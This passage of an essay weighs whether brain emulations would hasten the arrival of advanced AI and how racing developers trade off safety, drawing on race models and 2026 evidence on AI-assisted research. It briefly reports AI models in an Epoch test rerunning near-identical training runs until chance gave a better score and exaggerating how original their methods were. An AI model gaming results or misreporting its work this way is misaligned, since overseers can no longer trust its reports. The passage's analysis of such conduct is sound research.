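If w, the share of research time spent waiting on experiments, is a tenth, even infinitely fast researchers would finish only ten times sooner, so 150 years of work would still take 15. This waiting would delay de novo AI far more than anything in Hanson's four replies. To go faster, developers would have to reduce it by running more experiments in parallel, running smaller ones, or choosing them more carefully.

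*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides some evidence on how far thinking can replace testing. Twenty AI models each attempted eight open-ended research tasks, such as choosing training data for a small language model. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments one at a time on a single H100 chip, with a budget of 40 chip-hours. Twenty-four human experts also did the tasks under the same limits, and the best human attempt at each task was the baseline.

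In one test, Jaffe and Sherburn made a model, Claude Opus 5.0, keep thinking while its experiments ran. It wrote down numerical predictions, decided in advance when to abandon an experiment, and read more of the literature. This raised its output per chip-hour by a factor of 1.38 but cost 53 percent more money overall. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no real gain. In another test, models tried to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from descriptions and earlier results. The newest models have closed about half the gap between a naive guess and the best accuracy that random noise allows. Fast emulations could reduce waiting by skipping experiments whose results they can predict, but perhaps not by a factor of a thousand.

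More hardware is at best a partial substitute for more time. Jaffe and Sherburn note that extra chips let a researcher try more ideas at once, but only extra time allows one result to inform the next experiment. A fast emulation would have plenty of time to think between experiments, but the experiments would take as long as they do now.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses an equation for how labour and experiments combine:

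software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

A thousandfold increase in labour speeds up progress about 45-fold if compute is fixed, and a thousandfold if compute for experiments grows by the same factor. The equation probably overstates how much fast emulations would speed up progress, because it assumes that labour can make up for any shortage of compute and leaves out the order in which experiments have to happen.

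In an emulation economy, researchers and experiments would run on the same stock of chips. A firm that faced this equation would make the most progress by giving 55 percent of its chips to researchers and 45 percent to experiments. Early on, each researcher would take up chips that could run many experiments. An emulation that needs 20,000 chips to run at human speed uses 20,000 chip-hours every hour, enough for 500 complete attempts at a TasteVal task.

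### What AI has done to AI research so far

AI companies already have something like the army of researchers the objection describes. They can run as many copies of a model as their hardware allows, and each copy works faster than a person and without breaks. The effect on their research is therefore the closest available evidence of what such an army would do.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at the AI company Anthropic between August and October 2026. Its best estimate is that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's version of a general capability index since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models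 from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from increasing over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

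Tadepalli thinks the 80 percent is too high. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy more compute for their experiments, and that compute also contributes to the acceleration. Counting it separately brings AI's own share below half. A firm that hired fast emulations would have the same reason to buy more chips, so research labor and compute would probably grow together, and the case with fixed compute is too pessimistic.

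A doubling is a modest gain from so much extra labour. Anthropic says its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view that some colleagues dispute, argues from this figure that if the code is of equal quality, coding agents alone have more than doubled each researcher's effective output. Either way, most of the eightfold increase in code has not turned into faster progress, as Hanson would expect.

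But the labour was not equivalent to a top researcher's. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), up from under 1 percent in February. "Leads" means that the AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how much of it was automated. Because Claude graded its own contribution, the estimate is not strong evidence of the level, but the rise since February is too steep to be explained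 by generous grading alone.

Jaffe and Sherburn's main results suggest that AI models have improved faster at using compute efficiently in research than at producing better final results. The best model they tested, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much compute as the best human experts to reach a comparable score, a multiplier of 2.3 with a wide interval of 1.15 to 4.37. That multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of the final result, regardless of the compute used, has not accelerated in this way and doubles only about every 15 months.

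The tasks also have a clear score, which most frontier research lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, two models' multipliers fell by roughly half, though the drop could be due to chance with so few tasks.

None of the 540 classified model submissions contained an invented component, meaning one with no precedent in the literature, and neither did any of the human submissions. About 72 percent of the human submissions combined known parts, 20 percent tuned a known recipe, and 8 percent changed the structure of something borrowed. Forty chip-hours may be too little for anyone to invent much.

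*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a direct test of invention at Epoch AI. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each got 3,000 chip-hours to devise a training technique as good as one that people had recently published and the models had not seen. Sol's method achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method didn't help. Both models reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and both made their methods sound more original than they were. Owen and Bye concluded that a person would have to check all such work carefully, which removes much of the saving. Newer models that had probably seen the published method in training did better but still didn't match it.

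Emulations would matter most here, even to a company that already had good AI. The company could run as many copies of the people who invented the human method as its hardware allowed, and they could propose new methods and check the models' output. The AI could do the coding and tuning at a small fraction of an emulation's cost. Together they might work much faster than either would alone, so the twofold speed-up at Anthropic is more likely to underestimate than overestimate what emulations would add.

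However, a team of emulations and AI is less likely to start a self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues measure AI's ability in points on Epoch AI's general capability index. They calculate that each point would have to raise effective research effort by about 15 percent for progress to sustain itself, and estimate the actual figure at about 9 percent. Jaffe and Sherburn add the effect of better-chosen experiments, which could lift the total over the threshold, but mostly if the laboratory is fully automated. If a third of the research budget still pays for human researchers, progress sustains itself only under favourable assumptions, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30 percent of spending. Spending on emulated researchers would have the same effect because they don't improve when the AI does, so a firm would reach the threshold only as it stopped needing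 them.

### The sum with fewer doublings left

Hanson's premise of two to four centuries has not held up. An unsigned comment under his post calls for a declaration that it "has aged badly". That is a fair criticism of the premise, but his points about cost and returns hold up better.

Hanson's own view seems to have changed less than the field's. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a critical response, quotes a later post in which he still expected the next great jump in growth "sometime in the next few centuries". In an interview on the podcast Cognitive Revolution, which also covered large language models, he and the host discussed reaching full human-level AI in the next 60 to 90 years. If he still expects roughly that, the present economy would double four to six more times first. The 2026 memo on emulation gives five to ten years as the most probable range, or one to two thirds of a doubling.

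The next table repeats his basic calculation for each estimate, using both a one-month doubling time and the two-year doubling time from one version of his more conservative growth model.

| Time left without emulations | Doublings left | If output doubles monthly | If output doubles every two years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 150 years (Hanson's original example) | 10 | 10 months | 20 years |
| 60 to 90 years | 4 to 6 | 4 to 6 months | 8 to 12 years |
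| 5 to 10 years | 0.33 to 0.67 | 10 to 20 days | 8 to 16 months |

The 10 to 20 days in the bottom row can't be right, because training one large model would take longer than that. If the last stage required three or four large training runs of three months each, one after another, it would take about a year, however fast the researchers thought or the economy grew. Smaller runs or a lucky first attempt could cut that to a few months, but even a year is much sooner than five to ten years.

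Emulations would also have to become far cheaper before monthly doubling could begin. On recent hardware trends, that would take more than a decade after the first emulation, and AI research would continue in the meantime. Unless emulations became cheap much faster than that, a world that started with AI at its 2026 level would probably have de novo AI before it had an emulation economy.

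## Would racing make competitors cut safety?

A developer that wants to finish sooner can pay for more research or skip precautions. Suppose that testing a new AI system properly takes two months and a rival is six weeks behind. If the leader completes its tests and the rival skips them, the rival finishes first.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice mathematically. The teams in the model could be companies, clans or states, and the mathematics doesn't depend on whether the researchers are humans or emulations.

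### How the race works

There are n teams. Each has a capability c, which is a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is

score = c − s.

The team with the highest score builds the AI first. With probability s, which depends only on that team's precautions, the AI works as intended, and with probability 1 − s it causes a disaster that hits everyone.

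Each team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Dropping every precaution raises a team's score by 1, so μ measures how much skill matters relative to skipping precautions. If μ is 10, a strong team can usually be careful and still win. If μ is close to 0, a slightly more reckless team beats a more skilful one, and the teams end up taking no precautions.

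Armstrong and colleagues solve for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. They suggest that real teams might reach it in small steps, with each team cutting its safety a little in response to the others.

### Two teams that can see each other

Suppose there are two teams and each knows exactly how capable the other is. Let D be the leader's advantage in capability, and let s be the level of safety the leader chooses.

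To overtake, the rival has to choose a safety level just below s − D. It would then win, and its payoff would be about s − D, the chance that its own AI works. If it holds back instead, the leader wins and the rival gets (1 − e)s. The rival therefore holds back as long as

(1 − e)s ≥ s − D, which rearranges to s ≤ D / e.

The leader sets s = D/e, or 1 if D/e is more than 1. If it were any more careful, the rival would overtake it. If it were any less careful, it would add risk for nothing, because it is winning already. With a lead of 0.2, the results are:

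| Enmity (e) | Leader's safety (s) | Chance of disaster | Rival's payoff, whether it holds back or overtakes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% | 0.8 |

At maximum enmity, the leader can spend only its lead on safety. At e = 0.4, it can spend two and a half times its lead, because the rival would rather let a fairly careful leader win than take the extra risk of overtaking. The rival never builds AI in any of these cases, but the threat that it might is enough to produce an 80 percent chance of disaster.

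### What the teams know

Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens if each team knows only its own capability, and if no team knows even that.

Take the case of complete ignorance. All the teams choose the same s, so each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth es to it, since it gets s rather than (1 − e)s. But if it was going to win anyway, its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

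s = μ / (en),

with s again limited to 1. More enmity makes winning more valuable. More teams make each one less likely to win, so each has less reason to worry about the safety of an AI it probably won't build.

If a team knows only its own capability c, the same kind of reasoning gives

s = c / (e(n − 1) + 1).

Weak teams now cut corners because they know they are weak, while strong ones can afford to be careful.

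With full information, safety depends on the gap between the two best teams. On average this gap is μ/(n + 1), so it shrinks as more teams join. The formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0% | 10% | 5% |
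| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0% | 3% | 12% |

Armstrong and colleagues were most surprised to find that racing is always safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close, has more reason to take risks.

It is less clear whether teams should know each other's capabilities. When each team knows only its own, any winner that cuts safety must be weak, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. This is less likely with more teams, so the risk at low enmity falls from 10 percent with two teams to 3 percent with five. When teams know each other's capabilities, one close rival is enough to make even a very capable leader cut safety. But two teams with little enmity are safer with this information, because a lead of 0.1 is then enough for complete safety.

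### Copies as competitors

An emulation economy would probably have more teams. Today, a firm that wants a first-rate laboratory has to hire people away from its rivals. In an emulation economy it could rent copies of them, so only money would limit entry. A team of 10,000 fast researchers would cost $100 billion a year, a thousandth of all wages in an economy of ten billion emulations, and dozens of firms, clans and states might be able to afford it. With 20 teams, full information, maximum enmity and μ still at 2, the chance of disaster is about 90 percent.

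Extra teams would be dangerous even if they added nothing to total research spending. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Bueno de Mesquita et al., 2026) shows that splitting an industry into more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

Copying would also narrow the differences in skill between laboratories. If every laboratory can hire copies of the same star researcher, rivals will differ mainly in hardware and secrets. If this cuts μ from 2 to 0.5, the chance of disaster with two bitter rivals and full information rises from 42 to 83 percent.

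However, much safety work consists of thinking, which fast emulations could do during a training run. Skipping that work would then save little time, which has the same effect as a higher μ. Precautions that need machine time, such as testing a finished system on thousands of tasks, would still slow a team down. Armstrong and colleagues recommend steering research towards methods where taking risks gives a team little advantage, and cheap, fast safety researchers would have some of the same benefit.

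Enmity depends partly on the size of the prize. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) points out that enmity can be high because two states are old rivals, or because the technology is so powerful that losing would itself be a catastrophe. States building a new fighter jet are unlikely to take great risks even against a bitter enemy, because coming second is only slightly worse than coming first.

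This makes the disagreement between Hanson and Bostrom about prizes important for safety. If automation brings many small prizes, a firm that misses one keeps most of what it had, and enmity might be 0.1. If building the first general system determines who controls the economy, enmity is close to 1. In the model, the chance of disaster is 37 percent with 20 firms and an enmity of 0.1, slightly lower than with two firms and an enmity of 1. Enmity could also be low if copies of one person staffed both teams, although the firms' owners might still want to win.

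### When the better team can lose

Secrets would be hard to keep in an emulation economy. Members of one clan would work for rival firms, and a thief who stole a copy of a researcher would get everything that researcher knew. In the 2013 model, such leaks increase the danger when the rivals are bitter, but that result depends on assuming that the team with the higher score always wins.

Emery-Xu and colleagues replaced that assumption with a probability. If k is a team's capability minus its safety, then

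chance that team 1 wins = exp(m × k₁) / (exp(m × k₁) + exp(m × k₂)).

The number m measures how decisive the race is. If team 1 is ahead by 0.2, it wins 55 percent of the time when m is 1, 73 percent when m is 5 and 98 percent when m is 20. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the 2013 model.

More luck generally makes the race safer, because a team that cuts corners can no longer count on winning. Luck also affects whether sharing information is safer than secrecy. In a simulated race between two states with enmity of 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, sharing is more dangerous when m is above about 6 and safer when m is below that.

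Teams that learn the gap between them is wide compete less, while teams that learn it is narrow cut their precautions. A narrow gap tempts them less if luck plays a large part, because taking slightly more risk hardly changes who wins. Under secrecy, a weak team still suspects that it is behind and keeps taking risks. Complete ignorance, where teams don't know even their own capability, remains at least as safe as secrecy in this version, but a developer with years of research behind it would know roughly how good it was.

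Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with cold war history. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets would soon have hundreds. The United States responded by building quickly. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. Better information might have prevented that buildup. In the case of Sputnik, information sped up the race. The American government learned that it was narrowly behind, and the United States launched a satellite within four months. These examples don't test the argument, since both governments had many other reasons to build missiles and satellites.

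How decisive a race among emulation firms would be is unclear. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one, and low when researchers are still searching for something that works. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from a pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing their results. By 1942 the American and British governments knew much more about what a bomb would require, and the race became more dangerous. An emulation economy that inherited the AI of 2026 might only need to scale up known methods, in which case m would be high and leaks would be harmful. If de novo AI needed a new idea, m would be lower and openness would help.

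They also find that each team takes less care if the loser's experiments can cause a disaster too, because its own caution then benefits it less. That condition seems realistic for AI, where several developers have powerful systems within months of each other. In another of their results, a careful state lowers its standards when it faces a careless one, so even an emulation firm that feared a disaster would take more risk if its rival didn't fear one.

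### Races in which rivals can respond

In both models, each team chooses its level of safety once, so it can't slow down, watch its rival and then decide whether to speed up again. Teams can't make agreements, and they know exactly how dangerous each shortcut is. Precautions also have no commercial benefit in the models, although real customers may avoid a system with a record of accidents.

In the 2013 model, a wider gap between rivals always makes the race safer, but that can change when a model includes time. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found that when rivals are only moderately hostile, or the one behind is weak, the trailing rival doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. If enmity is high, however, a wider gap makes the race more dangerous, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of an earlier version of that work.

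Some experimental evidence suggests that falling behind makes people reckless. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and players also responded to their opponent's last move. A laboratory game can't reproduce the fear of a real disaster, so the result is probably better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

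In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change how fast they develop AI at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, below a firm's top speed of 1. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own AI improves and shrinks at rate β as its rival's improves.

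Let λ be the constant rate of disaster that would make racing exactly as attractive as it is under the actual, changing risk. Then there are three possibilities:

| Danger of racing | What can happen |
| --- | --- |
| λ below (1 − g)(α − β) | Both firms race, and they can't sustain a safe pace |
| λ between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α | Both may race or both may keep to a safe pace |
| λ above (1 − g)α | Racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium |

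With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the boundaries for λ are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case in between, with λ at 0.9. Two level firms get 0.4 each, in units of their starting profit, if both keep pace with safety research, and 0.345 each if both race. But a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing, then speeds up once the rival has caught up, gets 0.340, about 1.5 percent less than if it had kept racing. Both firms can therefore remain stuck in a race even though both would prefer the safe pace.

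Two competing firms can stop racing if each expects the other to slow down too and can check that it has. If a firm can hide its progress for a time L, it can race in secret and gain a lead of L × (1 − g) before its rival reacts, where g is the safe pace as a fraction of full speed. With g at 0.5, six months of secrecy gives it a lead of three months of full-speed development. Longer secrecy therefore makes a safe pace harder to sustain.

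This need not contradict the 2013 finding that information is dangerous. That finding concerns knowledge of how capable a rival is, which may reveal that the race is close. Knowing that a rival has slowed down makes it safer to do the same.

Whether firms race also depends on whether they trust their rivals to stop. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study firms that can stop but can't restart. If each firm thinks its rival is quite likely to be the kind that never stops, both race until disaster strikes. Faster monitoring doesn't always help, because a firm that will quickly learn that its rival has stopped may wait for the rival to stop first.

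### What AI developers did in 2026

AI companies are the closest real example of such a race. Their behaviour can show whether companies with close rivals ever hold back, and how much they give up when they do. It can't confirm the formulas, because nobody can measure the companies' safety levels or enmity on a scale from 0 to 1.

In late 2026, Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It did so to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend, and to protect the model's weights from theft. No security incident had forced the decision. Chief executive Dario Amodei explained that six weeks is "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart (StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

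*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports a model in which the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues. A company that goes six weeks without a newer model may therefore lose a lot of sales but fall very little behind in the race.

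The company also promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research into making AI more capable. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that it would delay superintelligence by 37 days. During the wait, researchers can use the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026) compares the industry in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* to a car driving at 90 km/h through fog near the Grand Canyon, and says Anthropic's offer amounts to slowing to 85.

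These sacrifices are about what the 2013 model predicts for a leader with a hostile rival close behind. At maximum enmity, such a leader can give up no more than its lead for safety. If Anthropic's lead were three months, a six-week delay would use up half of it in calendar time, while losing two or three days would use up only about 3 percent.

Anthropic also weakened its promises under competition. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, which Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals* presents as a choice to race rather than delay risky AI. The article also reports that within hours of the US Defense Department cutting its use of Claude, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. A company that expects a rival to replace it so quickly has little reason to bind itself in advance. But Anthropic was still willing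 to act alone, and delayed its next model nine months after dropping the commitments.

Amodei has long argued that competition can also improve safety. At a Council on Foreign Relations event, he said that just before ChatGPT came out, Anthropic held back a model because it didn't want to start a race. The delay had commercial costs, and the race started anyway. He had more success with Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, which requires stricter precautions as models become more capable. Other companies adopted similar policies within months.

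One reason for this influence is recruitment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says rivals then become much more interested in those practices. Amodei is describing his own company's influence, so his account deserves some scepticism, but it identifies a benefit of safety that the 2013 model leaves out. If caution attracts better researchers, a team that cuts its precautions may also lose capability.

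Company leaders nevertheless say that acting alone isn't enough. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too, and he replied, "I think so" (quoted in Fudenberg and Koh). Amodei agreed, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to slow AI development deliberately. In November, Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before developers could use a much more capable new model to improve its successors.

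This is how firms would behave in the middle case of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where each would rather slow down but only if its rivals did too. It isn't strong evidence, because firms can ask for a rule without giving up much, and critics argue that regulation could mainly protect the companies already in front. Amodei also still opposes stopping or pausing AI development. The delays, which have been short, are better evidence of how much competition lets firms slow down.

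### Why emulation firms might behave differently

Amodei's argument about recruitment would be much weaker in an emulation economy. A laboratory today needs hundreds of good researchers, so it suffers if many of them object to its methods. A laboratory of emulations needs only a few who don't object, because it can copy them, as with Hanson's emulated lawyers. For the same reason, resignations and open letters would put much less pressure on the laboratory.

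Emulated workers would also have more to lose if a rival won than most employees of AI companies today, who could live on their savings. Emulations on subsistence wages have almost no savings and need income to keep running, so a rival's safe victory might be nearly as bad for them as a disaster. That would put their enmity close to 1. The owners who decide how fast to go could feel differently, particularly if they held shares in several competing firms.

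A delay of a given length would also set a firm back much further than it would today. Six weeks is a small part of the time today's economy takes to double, but an economy that doubled every month would grow to about 2.6 times its size in that time. A firm could pause for that long and keep its lead only if its rivals paused too.

Copying emulations would make it easier to check whether firms were cutting safety. Fudenberg and Koh note that outside evaluators working inside a company can reduce how long it can hide its progress, and METR already does this kind of work. In an emulation economy, rival firms could agree on one inspector they all trusted and put a copy in every laboratory for little more than the cost of the hardware. The copies would have the same training and apply the same standards. They would have to run as fast as the researchers they were watching, because at 1,000 times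 human speed, a week between inspections would give a firm 19 subjective years to work unobserved.

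## Would the leader have time to be careful?

Fast emulations could also give a careful developer far more time to think. In a talk based on joint work with Shulman, Salamon gives the example of the atomic bomb, which the United States built four years before any other country. If a project reached emulation with a four-year lead and had enough hardware to run its researchers at 1,000 times human speed, they would have 4,000 years of thinking time to design safety measures.

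*Superintelligence 27*, a later part of the reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, summarises a related argument of his. Emulations could extend the lead of whichever group developed them first, letting it build de novo AI with little disturbance from others. He also expects the second transition, from emulations to AI, to be less explosive than a direct jump to AI, because the emulations would already be numerous and fast compared with the new system. He thinks emulation probably lowers the risk of the first transition, but he leaves it unclear whether total risk falls once the second is added.

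If they are right, a leader could have time to be careful even with bitter rivals. In the 2013 race model, a leader with such rivals can be only as careful as its lead allows.

### The hardware behind 4,000 years

Salamon's example works only if the leader has a lot of hardware, because an emulation's cost rises with its speed. In *Scales*, a chapter of *The Age of Em*, Hanson explains why it seems feasible to run emulations at a million times human speed or more if energy and cooling are cheap. Neurons take at least 20 milliseconds to react, and the fastest circuits switch about 10 billion times faster. Even if a program needed 10,000 circuit cycles to work out whether a neuron fires, it would run a million times faster than the brain.

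Present-day clusters can't do anything like this. The 2026 estimate of running costs assumes a simulation advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds of brain time, with all its chips synchronising at every step. At 1,000 times human speed, each step would have to finish in a tenth of a microsecond, but a message's round trip between machines takes about a microsecond. The estimate puts the practical limit at about five times human speed, which would turn a four-year lead into 20 subjective years. Going much faster would require purpose-built, very compact machines, because a signal moving at half the speed of light covers only 15 metres in a tenth of a microsecond.

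The first fivefold speed-up would cost the leader almost nothing extra. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains that an emulation running twice as fast needs twice the computing power but about the same memory. Most of the 20,000 chips in the 2026 estimate are needed for their memory, so they have spare computing power. Beyond a fivefold speed-up, the leader has to buy more chips. At 1,000 times human speed, one researcher would need about four million chips, even if someone solved the problem of synchronising them. Ten such researchers would use every AI chip in the world at the end of 2026, as counted in the same estimate. If chips became a thousand times cheaper, a team of 100 at that speed would cost about $28 billion over four years, which a large company or a state could afford.

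So the leader gets its 4,000 years only if hardware is already cheap and plentiful when emulation first works. That could happen if computational neuroscience is the bottleneck, as Salamon thinks is most likely, because chips would keep improving while neuroscientists caught up. But rivals could buy the same chips. Bostrom worries that abundant hardware gives small projects a better chance, and that they are less likely to care about safety. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its impact more gradual. The abundant hardware that gives the leader more time to think would therefore also leave everyone else less time to adjust.

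### Waiting for the computers

If a full safety test of a new system takes two months, the leader can run 24 tests one after another in four years, however fast its researchers think. To a researcher thinking at 1,000 times human speed, each test would seem to last 167 years.

*The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, explores this problem using an idea from a Japanese cartoon, a sealed room in which a year passes for every day outside. A team of programmers could come out the next day with a year's worth of new code, but someone would still have to test it in the real world. The essay finds surprisingly few uses for the room, mainly in races where a head start is worth millions of dollars. The people inside can't send an email or order a missing part, and a small group without outside critics can easily waste months on a mistake.

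Emulations would avoid many of these problems, as the essay points out. They could use the internet, though at 1,000 times human speed a page that loads in one second would seem to take 17 minutes. They wouldn't age, and they could do other work while they waited or slow down to human speed. But a leader that isolated its researchers to protect its secrets would make their situation more like the room. If many of the researchers were copies of the same few people, they would also be likely to share blind spots.

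Salamon counts the slowness of computers relative to emulations as a safety benefit. She cites Yudkowsky's joke that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Emulations would speed up along with their computers, so for them the minimum would stop dropping, and they could keep better track of the AI programs they were testing. In the conference abstract *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, Salamon adds that fast emulations would have more thinking available per unit of computing power. She expects this to favour deep theory over brute-force methods that rely on hardware.

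Whether thinking becomes more plentiful relative to computing depends on the price of chips. In the 2026 estimate, an hour of an emulation's thought takes between 4,000 and 20,000 chip-hours. At the 2026 price of $2 per chip-hour, that costs $8,000 to $40,000, compared with $100 for an hour of a human researcher's time. An emulation laboratory would then have more reason than a human laboratory to rely on brute force. If chips became more than 400 times cheaper, an hour of an emulation's thought would cost less than the human's hour even at the high end of the estimate, and Salamon's claim would be correct. An emulation economy could hardly exist before chips were that cheap.

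### When rivals are fast too

In an emulation economy, the leader's rivals would also have emulations, so they would catch up faster. Suppose a rival is four years behind at human speed and needs only to think to catch up. At 1,000 times human speed, it catches up in 35 hours. The leader experiences those 35 hours as four years, which is no more time than it would have had at human speed.

Now suppose that two of the four years are physical delays, such as building a chip plant. Those two years remain, which gives the leader 2,000 subjective years. Its extra time comes entirely from steps its rivals can't speed up. One example is scanning a brain, which would take two to four months by the 2026 estimate, even with a huge amount of equipment working in parallel. A rival that needed its own scan would give the leader at least 167 subjective years.

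If the two projects have equal resources, building the AI takes both of them the same time. Only the leader's additional safety work has to fit inside its lead:

S / k + W < L

S is the number of subjective years its team spends thinking about safety, k is the team's speed relative to humans, W is the calendar time taken by safety tests that nobody can speed up, and L is the lead in calendar time. The rival, in this calculation, does no safety work at all. With two months of tests and researchers at 1,000 times human speed, the leader has this much time to think:

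| Lead | Calendar time left after tests | Subjective time left for thinking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four years | 46 months | About 3,800 years |
| Four months | 2 months | 167 years |
| One month | None | None |

The four-year lead isn't compatible with Hanson's fastest growth rate. If output doubles every month, it doubles 48 times in four years and grows by a factor of about 280 trillion. A competitor four years behind would have an economy smaller by the same factor and could hardly compete. The example makes more sense if output doubles every two years, because the economy then only quadruples during the lead.

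If the economy doubles every 15 years, four years is about a quarter of a doubling time. If it doubles every month, the same fraction is eight days, or 22 subjective years at 1,000 times human speed. A one-month lead would be generous by that standard, giving each researcher 83 subjective years. At the invented price of $10,000 a year for an emulation at human speed, a team of 100 would cost about $83 million for the month.

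The leader would easily have time for that much thinking, but its two months of tests would not fit into one month. It could use more chips to run more of the tests in parallel. If that cut the tests to three weeks, the team would have about 26 subjective years left for thinking. But some tests need calendar time, such as watching whether a system behaves differently after weeks of use, and more chips would not shorten those.

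### Theft

A theft could end the lead at once. A rival could steal an emulation instead of doing the research and scanning itself, or steal a finished AI design instead of inventing one. The first Soviet atomic bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed an American design that Soviet spies had obtained. Without that spying, the four-year lead in Salamon's example would probably have been longer.

An emulated researcher would be difficult to steal quietly over a network, but the leader's AI research would be much easier to steal. The state of an emulation's synapses would take up 3 to 5 petabytes, according to the 2026 estimate. Copying four petabytes at 100 gigabits per second takes nearly four days, which would give a guard running at 1,000 times human speed ten subjective years to notice. Copying a one-terabyte file containing an AI model or research notes would take 80 seconds, or 22 subjective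 hours for the guard.

The researchers would still have reason to fear theft, because a thief could make a stolen copy of them work on any terms. They would therefore put up with strict security for their own sake, which would help the leader.

The thief would also need computers to run what it stole. Eckersley and Sandberg conclude that emulation would be comparatively safe if owners could enforce their property rights in computing time. If computing time is easy to steal, they think the arrival of emulation is more likely to destabilise relations between states. One likely reason is that a state that hacked into a rival's data centres could gain millions of emulated workers while the rival lost them, so each side would have a reason to attack first.

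The leader might itself attack its rivals. Salamon warns that a single clan of emulations could take over by hacking, and a project with centuries of extra thinking time could use them to find weaknesses in its rivals' computers. Rivals that expected this would have little reason to wait while the leader worked on safety.

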